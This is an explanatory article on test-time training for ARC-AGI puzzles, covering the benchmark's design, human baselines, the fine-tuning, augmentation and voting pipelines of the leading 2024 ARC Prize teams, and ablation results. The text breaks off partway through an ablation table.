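# Test-time training on ARC-AGI: what fine-tuning on each puzzle shows about adaptation and uneven AI ability

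## ARC-AGI puzzles and why they showed AI ability to be uneven

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI) is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher, published in 2019 as a test of general reasoning in machines. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, though definitions differ widely.

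People can solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles. For about five years AI systems could not, even as they became good at programming, mathematics and written language. In 2024 entrants to a public contest, the ARC Prize, raised the best score on its hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5%. The leading entries relied on test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its model on a puzzle's solved examples before answering it, then discards the changes. Their success bears on whether AI systems that can do expert work fail at simple things because they cannot adapt to a task as they meet it.

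The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1 because there are two later versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but makes the puzzles harder, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces them with interactive games. The strongest models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field as of February 2026, reports a top score above 96%. The gap that made the puzzles famous has therefore closed, though only recently.

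### One puzzle, and what counts as solving it

One ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has two demonstration pairs, each an input grid and its correct output grid. The input grids contain red line segments. In the output grids, a pale blue diamond surrounds each segment, which is the diamond's axis of symmetry. The test input is another grid with red segments, and its output is not given. No text states the rule, so the solver has to notice that the red lines matter, work out from the two examples what size of diamond each line should get, and draw the result.

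Most puzzles have three to five demonstration pairs and a single test input. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver chooses the dimensions of the answer as well as the colour of every cell. The answer must match the correct grid exactly, so a 20-by-20 answer with 399 of its 400 cells right scores zero. A solver gets two attempts. Chollet's original rules allowed three, which matters when comparing older scores with newer ones.

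Exact matching strictly checks the output grid but not the reasoning that produced it. A solver can reach the right grid using a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend and that would fail on another example. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing reasoning models with people on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles grouped by concept. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

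### What the puzzles assume, and Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet restricted the puzzles to what developmental psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke, call core knowledge, the abilities that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. These include the idea that objects hold together and persist, the idea that some things pursue goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. The diamond puzzle draws on objects and symmetry. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a statement of principles by the nonprofit that runs the contests, explains the restriction using written English as an example. A puzzle in English would penalise both a machine that had not read masses of English text and a person who did not speak the language, without measuring the reasoning of either.

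Behind this lies a definition. Chollet (2019) called a system's intelligence a measure of its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three things. Priors are what the system brings to a task before encountering it. Experience is the information it then receives about the task. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the situations in the test depart from the ones the system has already seen. Chollet stated the definition formally in terms of algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In outline the formula looks like this:

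intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also weights each task by how much the skill is worth. Suppose two systems both solve 50 puzzles out of 100. One has core knowledge and sees three demonstration pairs per puzzle, while the other has also practised on several hundred thousand similar puzzles. Their skill is equal, but the denominator is far larger for the system that practised, so by Chollet's measure it is much less intelligent. ARC Prize similarly says that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill.

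Chollet also distinguished kinds of generalisation, and *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* gives examples of them. An image classifier that can handle new photographs of familiar things shows local generalisation. Broad generalisation means handling situations the system's creator could not have foreseen, and extreme generalisation means adapting to unknown tasks across an unknown range of fields. The hidden ARC puzzles test for more than local generalisation, because they are new to the developers as well as to the system.

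In ARC, the "skill" is only the rule of a single puzzle, and the "experience" is that puzzle's demonstration pairs. The format does not require solvers to carry what they learn from one puzzle to the next, so ARC-AGI-1 does not test continual learning, in which learning accumulates across tasks.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills captures the broad everyday notion, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This position seems fair. On this view, the puzzles still test something real, but their scores are weaker evidence of how close AGI is.

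### Unevenness, and how well people do

AI ability is uneven, or "jagged", when a system does well on some tasks but fails on others that people find no harder. Showing this requires evidence that the system succeeds at something people find difficult and fails at something they do not. Chollet and his colleagues chose puzzles that people would find easy, on the principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The evidence from these puzzles therefore depends on how easy people find them, and published figures for human performance range from about 60% to 98%.

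The high figures come from two people who attempted the original private set of puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. The online commentary *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% ARC Prize lists as its human score for ARC-AGI-1 is one person's result. It reports finding nothing more about the two testers and reasonably assumes that they were not picked at random.

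A much larger study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), gives a different picture. The researchers recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who between them attempted all 800 published puzzles. Most workers received five puzzles at random, with no time limit. They had three attempts at each and learned after every attempt whether it was right. About ten people tried each puzzle in the public evaluation set, and about twelve tried each in the easier training set. Workers earned $10 and could earn a $1 bonus for solving one randomly chosen puzzle and describing the solution adequately.

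| Result in LeGris and colleagues | Training set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average after one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average after two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average after three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one worker solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Machines get two attempts, so their scores on the public evaluation set should be compared with the human two-attempt average of 60.2%. The comparison is still inexact because the workers got feedback between attempts, while a contest program submits both answers without any. LeGris and colleagues also scored people only on each puzzle's first test input, which made a difference for the 19 evaluation puzzles with more than one. The human average is uncertain too, because 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation-set group did not complete their puzzles. The three-attempt average falls to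 55.9% if they would have failed everything they skipped, and rises to 68.9% if they would have solved everything.

Vahdati and colleagues put the average crowd worker's score on the public evaluation set at 77%, crediting ARC Prize and the crowd study. The study's average for that set is 64.2%, so 64% is the figure to use. The 77% probably comes from the training set, where the study's average is 76.2%, with an upper estimate of 77.2%. ARC Prize (2024) had made a similar mistake. Shortly after launching its 2024 contest, it admitted that it had wrongly presented its target score of 85% as the human average on the public evaluation set, when existing research had tested people only on the training set. LeGris and colleagues trace an earlier estimate of the human average, 83.8%, to just 40 training puzzles.

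The average paid worker misses more than a third of the evaluation puzzles, and one in six workers solved none of the puzzles they tried. LeGris and colleagues emphasize what people can do in principle, since at least one of ten strangers from the internet will almost always find the answer. That is true, but the ten people have up to thirty attempts between them. "Easy for humans" is true of careful, motivated people and of nearly every individual puzzle, but not of every person on every puzzle.

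### The evaluation sets and the contest rules

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles in four sets. The public training set of 400 is the easiest and works partly as a tutorial. The public evaluation set, another 400, is harder. Anyone can download its puzzles and answers, so they can end up in the text that companies use to train their models. The remaining 200 puzzles are unpublished. Organisers use the semi-private set of 100 to test commercial models, so the puzzles pass through the companies' servers and could in theory leak. They have used the private set of 100 only to test programs that run offline, and they take the contest's official scores from it. A system's score on one set is a poor guide to its score on another, so comparisons across sets need care.

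Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran the contests. At the launch of the 2024 ARC Prize, entrants could use one P100, a graphics processor several generations old, for at most 12 hours, with no internet connection. That allowed about seven minutes for each of the 100 puzzles. The previous contest had allowed a weaker processor and five hours, and the best entry of 2023 had used all of its time.

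The ban on internet access kept out the strongest language models, which companies such as OpenAI let outsiders use only online. Many people complained about this on the first day. ARC Prize answered that working offline makes cheating harder and scores more trustworthy. It said the cap on computing follows from the definition of intelligence, since without a cap a program could search through enormous numbers of candidate rules until one fitted. It conceded that nobody knew how much computing the puzzles ought to require, and that the initial limit was somewhat arbitrary. It also opened a secondary leaderboard for systems that need the internet, testing them on the public evaluation set and checking their scores on the semi-private set.

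### Scores before 2024

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the winning program in the first Kaggle contest, which ran for three months in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. By early 2024 the best score had reached only 33%, or 34% according to ARC Prize's launch update, which was slow progress by the standards of the field. Over the same period, language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, went from novelties to everyday tools.

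Language models did far worse on the puzzles than the contest programs did. When prompted directly for an answer, with only the demonstration pairs and the test input, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Chollet gave these figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and explained them by picturing a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. In his account, a prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model runs it. This can produce any level of skill on tasks that resemble the training data, but on a new kind of puzzle the model has no suitable program to retrieve and no way to combine the ones it has into something new.

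ARC-AGI puzzles clearly showed that AI ability was uneven. Systems of the same generation could write working code and answer specialist questions competently, yet they got 95% of these puzzles wrong, while an ordinary crowd worker got more than half of the published ones right. A lack of knowledge could not explain these failures, because the puzzles require almost none. If Chollet's account is right, the systems lacked the ability to adapt to a new task.

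Two facts complicate this reading. Language models usually received the grids as lists of numbers, whereas people saw coloured pictures, and people would also find the puzzles harder as columns of digits. More important, the score depended heavily on how the model was used. In the comparison by LeGris and colleagues, a method by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 candidate programs for each puzzle and submit the outputs on which most of them agreed. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 42% of the public evaluation set. The 5% and the 42% may come from different sets of puzzles, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. The model already had some ability to solve these puzzles that direct prompting did not bring out.

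Another weakness was that a machine could score points without anything one would call intelligence. Chollet wrote that basic brute-force search could reach up to 50%, presumably with many programs pooled, since the best single entry in 2020 managed about 20%. A high score was therefore less conclusive than a low one, which was good evidence that a system lacked something.

### How a program can go about a puzzle

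A neural network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A chatbot's weights don't change when somebody types in a question, even if the model learns from examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

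Fine-tuning is further training of a network after its main training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on medical notes. This changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour from then on, even on inputs unrelated to the new examples.

Augmentation makes new training examples out of old ones. Rotating or mirroring all the grids in an ARC puzzle, swapping the colours consistently, or reordering the demonstration pairs produces another coherent puzzle with essentially the same rule. If blocks fall to the bottom of the grid in the original, they slide to the left edge after a quarter turn clockwise. This can turn three demonstration pairs into hundreds with very little computation.

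Transduction means predicting the output grid directly from the demonstration pairs and the test input. In the diamond puzzle, a transductive solver would fill in the answer's cells one after another without stating a rule about lines and diamonds. A language model prompted directly for the answer works this way.

Induction means finding an explicit rule, typically a short computer program, and then applying it to the test input. Greenblatt's method and the brute-force programs both worked by induction. The brute-force programs tried combinations of simple grid operations until one turned every demonstration input into its output. The advantage of induction is that the solver can check a candidate rule against the demonstration pairs before using it. The solver can't check a grid produced by transduction this way, because it doesn't have the correct answer for comparison.

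## How a model is fine-tuned on a single puzzle

Test-time training (TTT), which the leading 2024 entries relied on, retrains a model on each puzzle for seconds or minutes before the model answers it. The training does not use the correct answer to the test input, because the solver does not have it.

### The definition and where it came from

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, describe the procedure in general terms that also fit the contest systems. Let θ₀ stand for the model's weights before it meets a puzzle p. The puzzle has K demonstration pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), and a test input x_test. D(p) is the training set that the program builds from the pairs, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right one. The procedure is then:

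1. Build D(p) from the demonstration pairs of p.
2. Starting from θ₀, find new weights θₚ ≈ the θ that minimises Σ L(d; θ), where the sum runs over all items d in D(p).
3. Predict ŷ by running the model with weights θₚ on the sequence x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x_test.
4. Go back to θ₀ before starting the next puzzle.

The sign ≈ appears because the program stops before fully minimising the loss. It makes a fixed, small number of updates of the form θ ← θ − η∇L, where the gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each weight rises and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Akyürek and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for their largest model. Training for too long takes extra time and can also lead a model to reproduce three examples perfectly without learning a rule that works on the next grid.

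Test-time training is older than its use on ARC. In 2018, Ben Krause and colleagues updated sequence models on data encountered during testing. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the method under its present name in 2020, for image classifiers tested on photographs unlike those in their training data. A test photograph has no label, so the training objective must be computed from the image alone, for example by hiding part of it and training the network to fill in the gap. ARC's demonstration pairs include their answers, so a program can train the model on the same kind of task it is about to face.

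*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) credits Jack Cole with first suggesting the method for ARC. Cole and a teammate, Osman, call it test-time fine-tuning in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (2025). An early version of their system won the 2023 ARCathon, a forerunner of the ARC Prize. A 2024 contestant's working log, *Iteration 4. Test time fine-tuning*, quotes an interview in which Cole's team, MindsAI, called the same method "active inference". The method does not depend on language models. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) applies it to a vision network with 18 million weights, compared with 8 billion in the larger models described below.

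### Three neighbouring kinds of adaptation

People use "adaptation" for several processes that leave a system in different states. Suppose a solver works through 100 puzzles in a row.

| Kind of adaptation | What changes during a puzzle | What remains for the next puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The network's internal activations as it processes the prompt | Nothing |
| Search or reasoning at inference | The text, programs or candidate grids that the system generates | Nothing in the model, though someone could save a program it found |
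| Test-time training | The weights, or a small set of added weights | Nothing, because the program goes back to θ₀ |
| Continual learning | The weights, or some other lasting store | What the system learned, which later puzzles build on |

In-context learning is step 3 alone, with θ₀ in place of θₚ. The demonstration pairs are part of the prompt and affect the output only through activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, which are discarded with the prompt. Search and reasoning at inference also leave the weights unchanged but use more computation on each answer. Examples are Greenblatt's method, which generates 8,000 candidate programs for each puzzle, and models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

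Test-time training differs from continual learning only in step 4, which makes every puzzle start from the same weights. Without it, each puzzle would start from the weights left over from the one before. The program would then be attempting continual learning, and new training would tend to overwrite the effects of old training.

The update for each puzzle can be kept after the model returns to θ₀. The code that Akyürek and colleagues released saves each puzzle's added weights as files, and they have put those files online. The adaptation is temporary because the program loads each file only for the puzzle that produced it.

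These kinds are distinct in principle, but working systems mix them. All three pipelines described below keep the demonstration pairs in the prompt while they predict, which is in-context learning. They also generate several candidate grids and choose among them, which is search. A score from such a system therefore measures the combination, and finding how much each part adds takes separate experiments.

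### Building a training set from three examples

Akyürek and colleagues used Meta's Llama language models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They had already fine-tuned these models on ARC-like puzzles, so θ₀ here means the weights after that training. The program writes each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

A puzzle might have three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, in which loose blocks fall to the bottom of the grid. The program has no answer to the real question, so it trains on practice questions made from the pairs using a leave-one-out method. It hides A's output and treats A's input as the question, with B and C as the examples. It then does the same with B and with C, which gives three practice puzzles with known answers.

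For each practice puzzle, the program adds two versions with the examples in random order, so three puzzles become nine. Two examples have only two possible orders, so at least three of the nine must be duplicates. Reordering produces more variety in puzzles with more examples.

The program then adds transformed copies of each item to the set, applying the same transformation to every input and output grid in the item. Akyürek and colleagues list 20 transformations. Six rotate the grid or flip it horizontally, vertically or along the diagonal. One shifts its contents by up to four cells, three double its height, its width or both, and four attach a mirror image to one side. The other six combine a rotation or flip with doubling. Nine items produce 180 transformed copies, for a total of 189 items with the originals. To save time, Akyürek and colleagues allow at most 250 items for each puzzle.

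| Items in the training set | Three pairs | Four pairs | Five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out puzzles | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| With two reordered versions of each | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| With 20 transformed versions of each of those | 189 | 252 | 315 |
| After the cap of 250 | 189 | 250 | 250 |

This count leaves out the program's second shuffle of the colours and examples, which follows the transformations. If the shuffling alters existing items, the three-pair puzzle stays at 189. If it adds a recoloured copy of each, the total is 378 and the cap cuts it to 250. Akyürek and colleagues do not say which happens, but the difference matters little to how the method works.

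The 189 items contain no more evidence about the rule than A, B and C did. Augmentation adds the assumption, usually correct, that the transformations preserve the rule. The blocks move in a different direction in each rotated copy, so a model that trains on all of these versions has to infer the direction from the examples in its input. A few transformations are less safe, such as shifting a grid's contents by four cells, which can break a rule that depends on where the edge is.

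### What the training changes

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models. For each cell, the model assigns a probability to every possible colour, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and only 0.01 when it is 0.99. The loss for a grid is the sum of the losses for its cells.

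Akyürek and colleagues count the loss on output grids only, and not on all of those. Take the practice puzzle whose examples are B and C, in that order, and whose question is A. The model predicts B's output first, but nothing that comes before it could reveal the rule, so the program leaves this prediction out of the loss. It counts C's output, which the model can work out from B, and then A's output, which it can work out from both. In symbols, the loss for one item with K examples is

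L = Σₙ₌₂ᴷ ℓ(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ) + ℓ(y_test | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x_test)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy of a single grid and the test pair is the one that the program held out. Each item therefore trains the model to find the rule after one example and again after two.

Updating all 8 billion weights for every puzzle would be slow, so the pipeline uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A network stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

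W′ = W + s · B · A

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling number. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with 8 billion weights, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 128, which Akyürek and colleagues used, B and A together hold about 1 million, one sixteenth as many. Training adjusts only B and A. The trained corrections together are called an adapter, and removing it restores θ₀.

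Each puzzle gets its own adapter. Akyürek and colleagues also tried training a single adapter on all the test puzzles together, but it solved fewer of them. A likely reason is that a correction that helps with a puzzle about falling blocks may be useless or harmful for one about symmetry.

The program goes through the training set twice, two items at a time. That comes to about 190 updates for the three-pair puzzle with 189 items and 250 for a puzzle at the cap.

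### Choosing two answers by a vote

Once the adapter is ready, the program runs the model on six versions of the real puzzle: the original, two rotations (by 90 and 180 degrees) and three flips (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). It presents each version with the demonstration pairs in two different orders, which gives twelve predictions. The model writes each predicted grid cell by cell, always taking the most probable colour. The program then reverses any rotation or flip so that the twelve grids can be compared.

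The vote has two rounds. In the first, the program groups predictions by transformation and keeps up to three of the most frequent grids in each group. If a group has fewer than three different grids, the program builds extra candidates, one by taking the most common version of each row across the group and another by doing the same with columns. In the second round, it submits the two grids with the most votes across all groups, breaking ties in favor of the untransformed version.

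Training and prediction together took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle, on an A100, a data-centre processor. The contest allowed the same 12 hours but on much weaker hardware, so Akyürek and colleagues could not enter this system and tested it on the public evaluation set instead. Teams that did enter had to make the same idea work with much less computation.

### The ARChitects' search and scoring

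Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann won the 2024 contest as the ARChitects. Their test-time training is shorter than that of Akyürek and colleagues, and their method of finding and choosing answers is more careful.

Franzen and colleagues first changed how grids are split into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The usual vocabulary merges some neighbouring digits, so two or three grid cells can become a single token. They cut the vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, so that each cell is exactly one token.

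For each puzzle they train a LoRA adapter of rank 32, a quarter of the rank in Akyürek and colleagues' pipeline. Their published settings list 64 epochs (passes over the training data) with one item at a time, while their main text gives 64 training steps. The two figures agree if the puzzle's demonstration pairs form a single training sequence, so that one pass is one step, which is the most likely reading. During training, the program rotates or reflects the puzzle, recolours it and reorders its pairs. As in the other pipeline, the loss covers every output grid except the first. This makes separate leave-one-out puzzles unnecessary, because the last pair in the sequence already serves as a question, with the earlier pairs as its examples. Three pairs have six possible orders, which with eight rotations and reflections gives 48 versions of the puzzle before any recolouring.

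Franzen and colleagues report that training took an average of 12 seconds per puzzle for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and 51 seconds for NeMo-Minitron, which has 8 billion. They measured these times on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that is faster than the contest's hardware. Training for each puzzle starts from the same fine-tuned base model.

Franzen and colleagues then use a depth-first search to find candidate grids, because sampling repeatedly from the model tends to produce the same grid while missing others that are nearly as probable. The probability of a grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells, each given the ones before it, so it can only fall as cells are added. The search builds a grid cell by cell, drops it as soon as its probability falls below a threshold T, and returns to the most recent cell with an untried colour.

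Suppose the model is certain about every cell except two. For one it gives blue 70% and green 30%, and for the other it gives blue 80% and red 20%. The four possible grids then have probabilities of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. With T at 9%, the value Franzen and colleagues chose, the search returns the first three grids and abandons the last one partway through. Since the probabilities of all grids add up to 100%, no more than eleven can exceed 9%, so the search stays small. It also needs to hold only one partial grid in memory at a time.

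The ARChitects run this search on 16 versions of each puzzle, using every rotation and reflection twice with different colours and example orders, and merge duplicate candidates. This left an average of 9.3 candidates per puzzle on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Lowering T to 0.5% left about 85 and took more than eight times as long, but barely improved the final score.

Choosing two grids out of nine is the harder part. The model writes each grid from the top left, so it has to fix the early cells before it has worked out the later ones, and an early mistake can lead to a wrong grid with a high probability. In a rotated version of the puzzle a different corner comes first, and the same mistake is less likely. So the program takes each candidate, transforms it to match each of 16 fresh versions of the puzzle, and computes the probability that the model assigns to it there. A candidate's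 score is the product of the 16 probabilities:

score(s) = Πⱼ P̂(φⱼ(s) | φⱼ(p))

Here s is the candidate grid, φⱼ is the j-th transformation and P̂ is the model's probability. Franzen and colleagues call this a product of experts, a term from earlier work by Geoffrey Hinton. The same model serves as a different "expert" for each version of the puzzle.

Multiplying a candidate's probabilities across versions of the puzzle penalizes disagreement between versions, which averaging does not. Suppose one candidate gets probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01 on two versions, while another gets 0.30 on both. The first has a slightly higher average (0.305 against 0.30), but the second has a much higher product (0.09 against 0.006).

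There is a theorem behind this, which Franzen and colleagues take from Hinton and prove again for their setting. Let P be the true distribution over answers, P̂ⱼ the model's distribution in version j, and P̄ the normalised geometric mean of the m distributions P̂ⱼ, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Then

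KL(P ‖ P̄) = (1/m) Σⱼ KL(P ‖ P̂ⱼ) + log Z, with log Z ≤ 0

Z is the sum of the unnormalised geometric mean over all possible grids. It cannot exceed 1, because a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean. So the combined distribution is at least as close to the truth as the versions are on average, and its advantage over that average grows the more they disagree. The theorem does not guarantee that combining beats the best single version. It also assumes that the transformations preserve the answer exactly, which rotations and consistent recolourings do for nearly every ARC puzzle.

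A transductive solver has no rule to check. The product score partly makes up for this by testing whether an answer stays probable when the puzzle looks different. A wrong answer can still pass if the model makes the same mistake in every version. The whole process, including training, averaged about three minutes per puzzle for the larger model. Franzen and colleagues put the cost at about two cents.

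### MindsAI's full update and vote

MindsAI, the team of Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel, built its system around LongT5, which has an encoder that processes the whole puzzle and a decoder that writes the answer. Models like Llama process each token using only the tokens before it, so they process a demonstration input before they have any information about the matching output. LongT5's encoder can also use the tokens that come after. Cole and Osman got substantially better results with LongT5 than with models of similar size that lack an encoder. They suspect that the encoder's access to later tokens was the cause, but they could not rule out other differences between the designs.

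MindsAI builds its training set with the same leave-one-out method, using rotations, flips, transpositions, recolourings and reorderings, but it trains all the weights in the model. Cole and Osman chose a full update as the simple and reliable option, since it is certain to be flexible enough for an unfamiliar rule, though they allow that lighter methods such as LoRA might also work. Restoring θ₀ after a full update means reloading the original weights, whereas a LoRA system only has to detach an adapter.

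The answering stage is called AIRV, for augment, infer, reverse and vote. The program rotates or flips the puzzle, runs the model on the transformed version, and reverses the transformation on the predicted grid. It repeats this for several transformations and chooses the grid that comes up most often. Each run uses beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and drops the least probable ones at every step.

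Beam search alone never returns the same grid twice, so its outputs can't be used for voting. AIRV can produce the same grid several times, and each repeat counts as a vote. Cole and Osman argue that these votes are reliable because a puzzle has many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so wrong predictions scatter across different grids while correct ones repeat. This holds when the errors are roughly independent. If the model misreads a puzzle the same way in every orientation, the most common grid will be wrong.

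Cole and Osman reported results on the private set with a limit of two hours on a single P100, or 72 seconds per puzzle including training. Their 2024 contest entry was a more optimised version of this system with more preparatory training.

### Why training could help when the examples are already in the prompt

The prompt includes a puzzle's demonstration pairs whether or not the program trains on them, and everything in the training set comes from those pairs. Training therefore adds no information about the rule, so any improvement must come from a change in how the network uses information it already had.

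The most obvious difference between test-time training and in-context learning is that training supplies an error signal. With in-context learning, the model processes a demonstration input and its output, but nothing checks whether it could have predicted that output. With its weights fixed, the model may be unable to reproduce the examples in its prompt and still go on to the test input. Training measures this error and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

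In 2022 Ekin Akyürek and other co-authors explored the possibility that in-context learning is a hidden form of training, in which the network carries out something like the updates of an ordinary learning algorithm while it processes a prompt. If language models did this well for any task, test-time training would be redundant. Akyürek and colleagues cite later evidence that in-context learning in language models does not always resemble any standard learning algorithm, and that small models do poorly on ARC when they only have examples in the prompt. This evidence suggests that a weight update could help but does not prove that it will. The product-of-experts theorem does not prove it either, because it concerns the choice among answers and would hold for a model that never trained on the puzzle.

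Cole and Osman offer two explanations, both hypotheses, and one concerns what they call framing. They describe a puzzle in which the answer is the colour of the only line that does not cross any other. In the first few examples, that line might also be the thinnest. A solver that uses thinness as the rule will extract information about thickness from every later grid and lose the information about crossings. Further processing cannot recover that information, so the solver has to process the grids again in a different way. A weight update makes this possible because it changes how the network handles the grids from its earliest layers onwards.

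Their other explanation is that the training makes the model more precise. A model can have the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, and ARC gives no credit for a near miss. If the model gives each correct cell in a 100-cell grid a probability of 0.99, its chance of getting the whole grid right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 0.999 per cell, the chance is about 90%. A brief round of training on one kind of grid could plausibly produce this small improvement per cell, which would more than double the score without teaching the model anything new about the rule.

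If the gains come from framing, test-time training helps a model find rules it would otherwise miss. If they come from precision, the model had already found the rule, and training only made it apply the rule more reliably. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to sort the wrong answers a model gives before test-time training into near misses and complete misreadings, then count how many of each the training corrects.

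Akyürek and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They also trained the model on single input-output pairs, without other examples in the prompt. The model then solved markedly fewer puzzles than it did after leave-one-out training, although both methods used the same pairs. So leave-one-out training does more than drill the model on a particular mapping from input to output. It also seems to improve the model's use of the examples in its prompt, which fits the framing explanation better. Akyürek and colleagues did not test this, and they mention a simpler possibility, that training on single pairs may update fewer parameters.

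Franzen and colleagues left out test-time training when they adapted their ARC system to Sudoku. The rules of Sudoku are the same in every puzzle, so the model had nothing new to learn from each one, and they fine-tuned it once on 128,000 Sudokus instead.

The most direct comparison of prompting with training comes from text tasks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the MIT work, extended the claim from ARC to few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples. The researchers used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. For each task, they put ten solved examples in the prompt and compared the model's accuracy with and without training on those ten, averaging over five random choices of examples. Training raised accuracy by at least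 five percentage points on nine tasks and by two to five points on three more. The difference was under two points on 13 tasks. Training lowered accuracy on the remaining two, by at least five points on the one that asks for the value of a logical expression.

In one group of tasks in that collection, the model must track objects that people swap among themselves. Training raised the score by between two and five points with three or five objects, and by at least five points with seven. This pattern fits the precision explanation, since a longer chain of swaps gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The evidence is weak, though, because the harder version may also have had more room to improve.

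## The 2024 ARC Prize results and how much per-puzzle training added

The 2024 ARC Prize ran from 11 June to 10 November. *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' technical report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), reports 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. The $600,000 grand prize required a score of 85% on the private set, and no team came near it.

| Team | Private-set score | Fine-tuned on each puzzle? |
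|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Yes, updating all the weights |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | Yes, with LoRA |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | Yes, alongside program writing |
| alijs (Agnis Liukis) | 40% | No, brute-force program search |
| William Wu | 37% | Method not described |
| PoohAI | 37% | Method not described |

Only teams that published their code could win. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so the first prize, which ARC Prize lists as $25,000, went to the ARChitects. Scores can end in a half because a puzzle with two test inputs earns half a point for each one solved.

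Fine-tuning on each puzzle did not guarantee a lead. Barbadillo fine-tuned a very small language model, with 0.5 billion weights, and tied with a program search that used no such training. Scores also depend partly on which puzzles are in the test. A system that could solve half of all puzzles of this kind would usually score between 40 and 60 on a random set of 100. The two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects is therefore very weak evidence of a difference in ability, but the 13-point gap between the ARChitects and the next teams probably reflects a real one.

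Cole and Osman later gave MindsAI's best private-set score in 2024 as 58%, citing ARC Prize's website. The version they tested in detail scored 39%, and they attribute the higher score to more optimisation and longer training on ARC-like puzzles. They do not explain why 58% is 2.5 points above the official 55.5%, which Chollet and colleagues give as the best score during the competition. The most likely explanation is a run after the deadline, but Cole and Osman do not confirm this, so 55.5% is the appropriate figure for the contest itself.

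According to Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI held both the 33% and the 55.5% scores and had begun fine-tuning on each puzzle in 2023. The 33% therefore almost certainly included test-time training already, so the rise to 55.5% does not measure what the method added. Measuring that requires comparing versions of a single system.

### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one component of a system and tests it again with the rest unchanged. Akyürek and colleagues did this with their smallest model, which has 1 billion weights, on 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty for humans. They report some results as the number of puzzles lost, and the totals below for those results are calculated by subtraction.

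| Version of the system | Solved out of 80 | Lost against the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full test-time training | 29 | – |
| No test-time training, only the earlier fine-tuning | 5 | 24 |
| No rotated, flipped or otherwise transformed copies | 13 | 16 |
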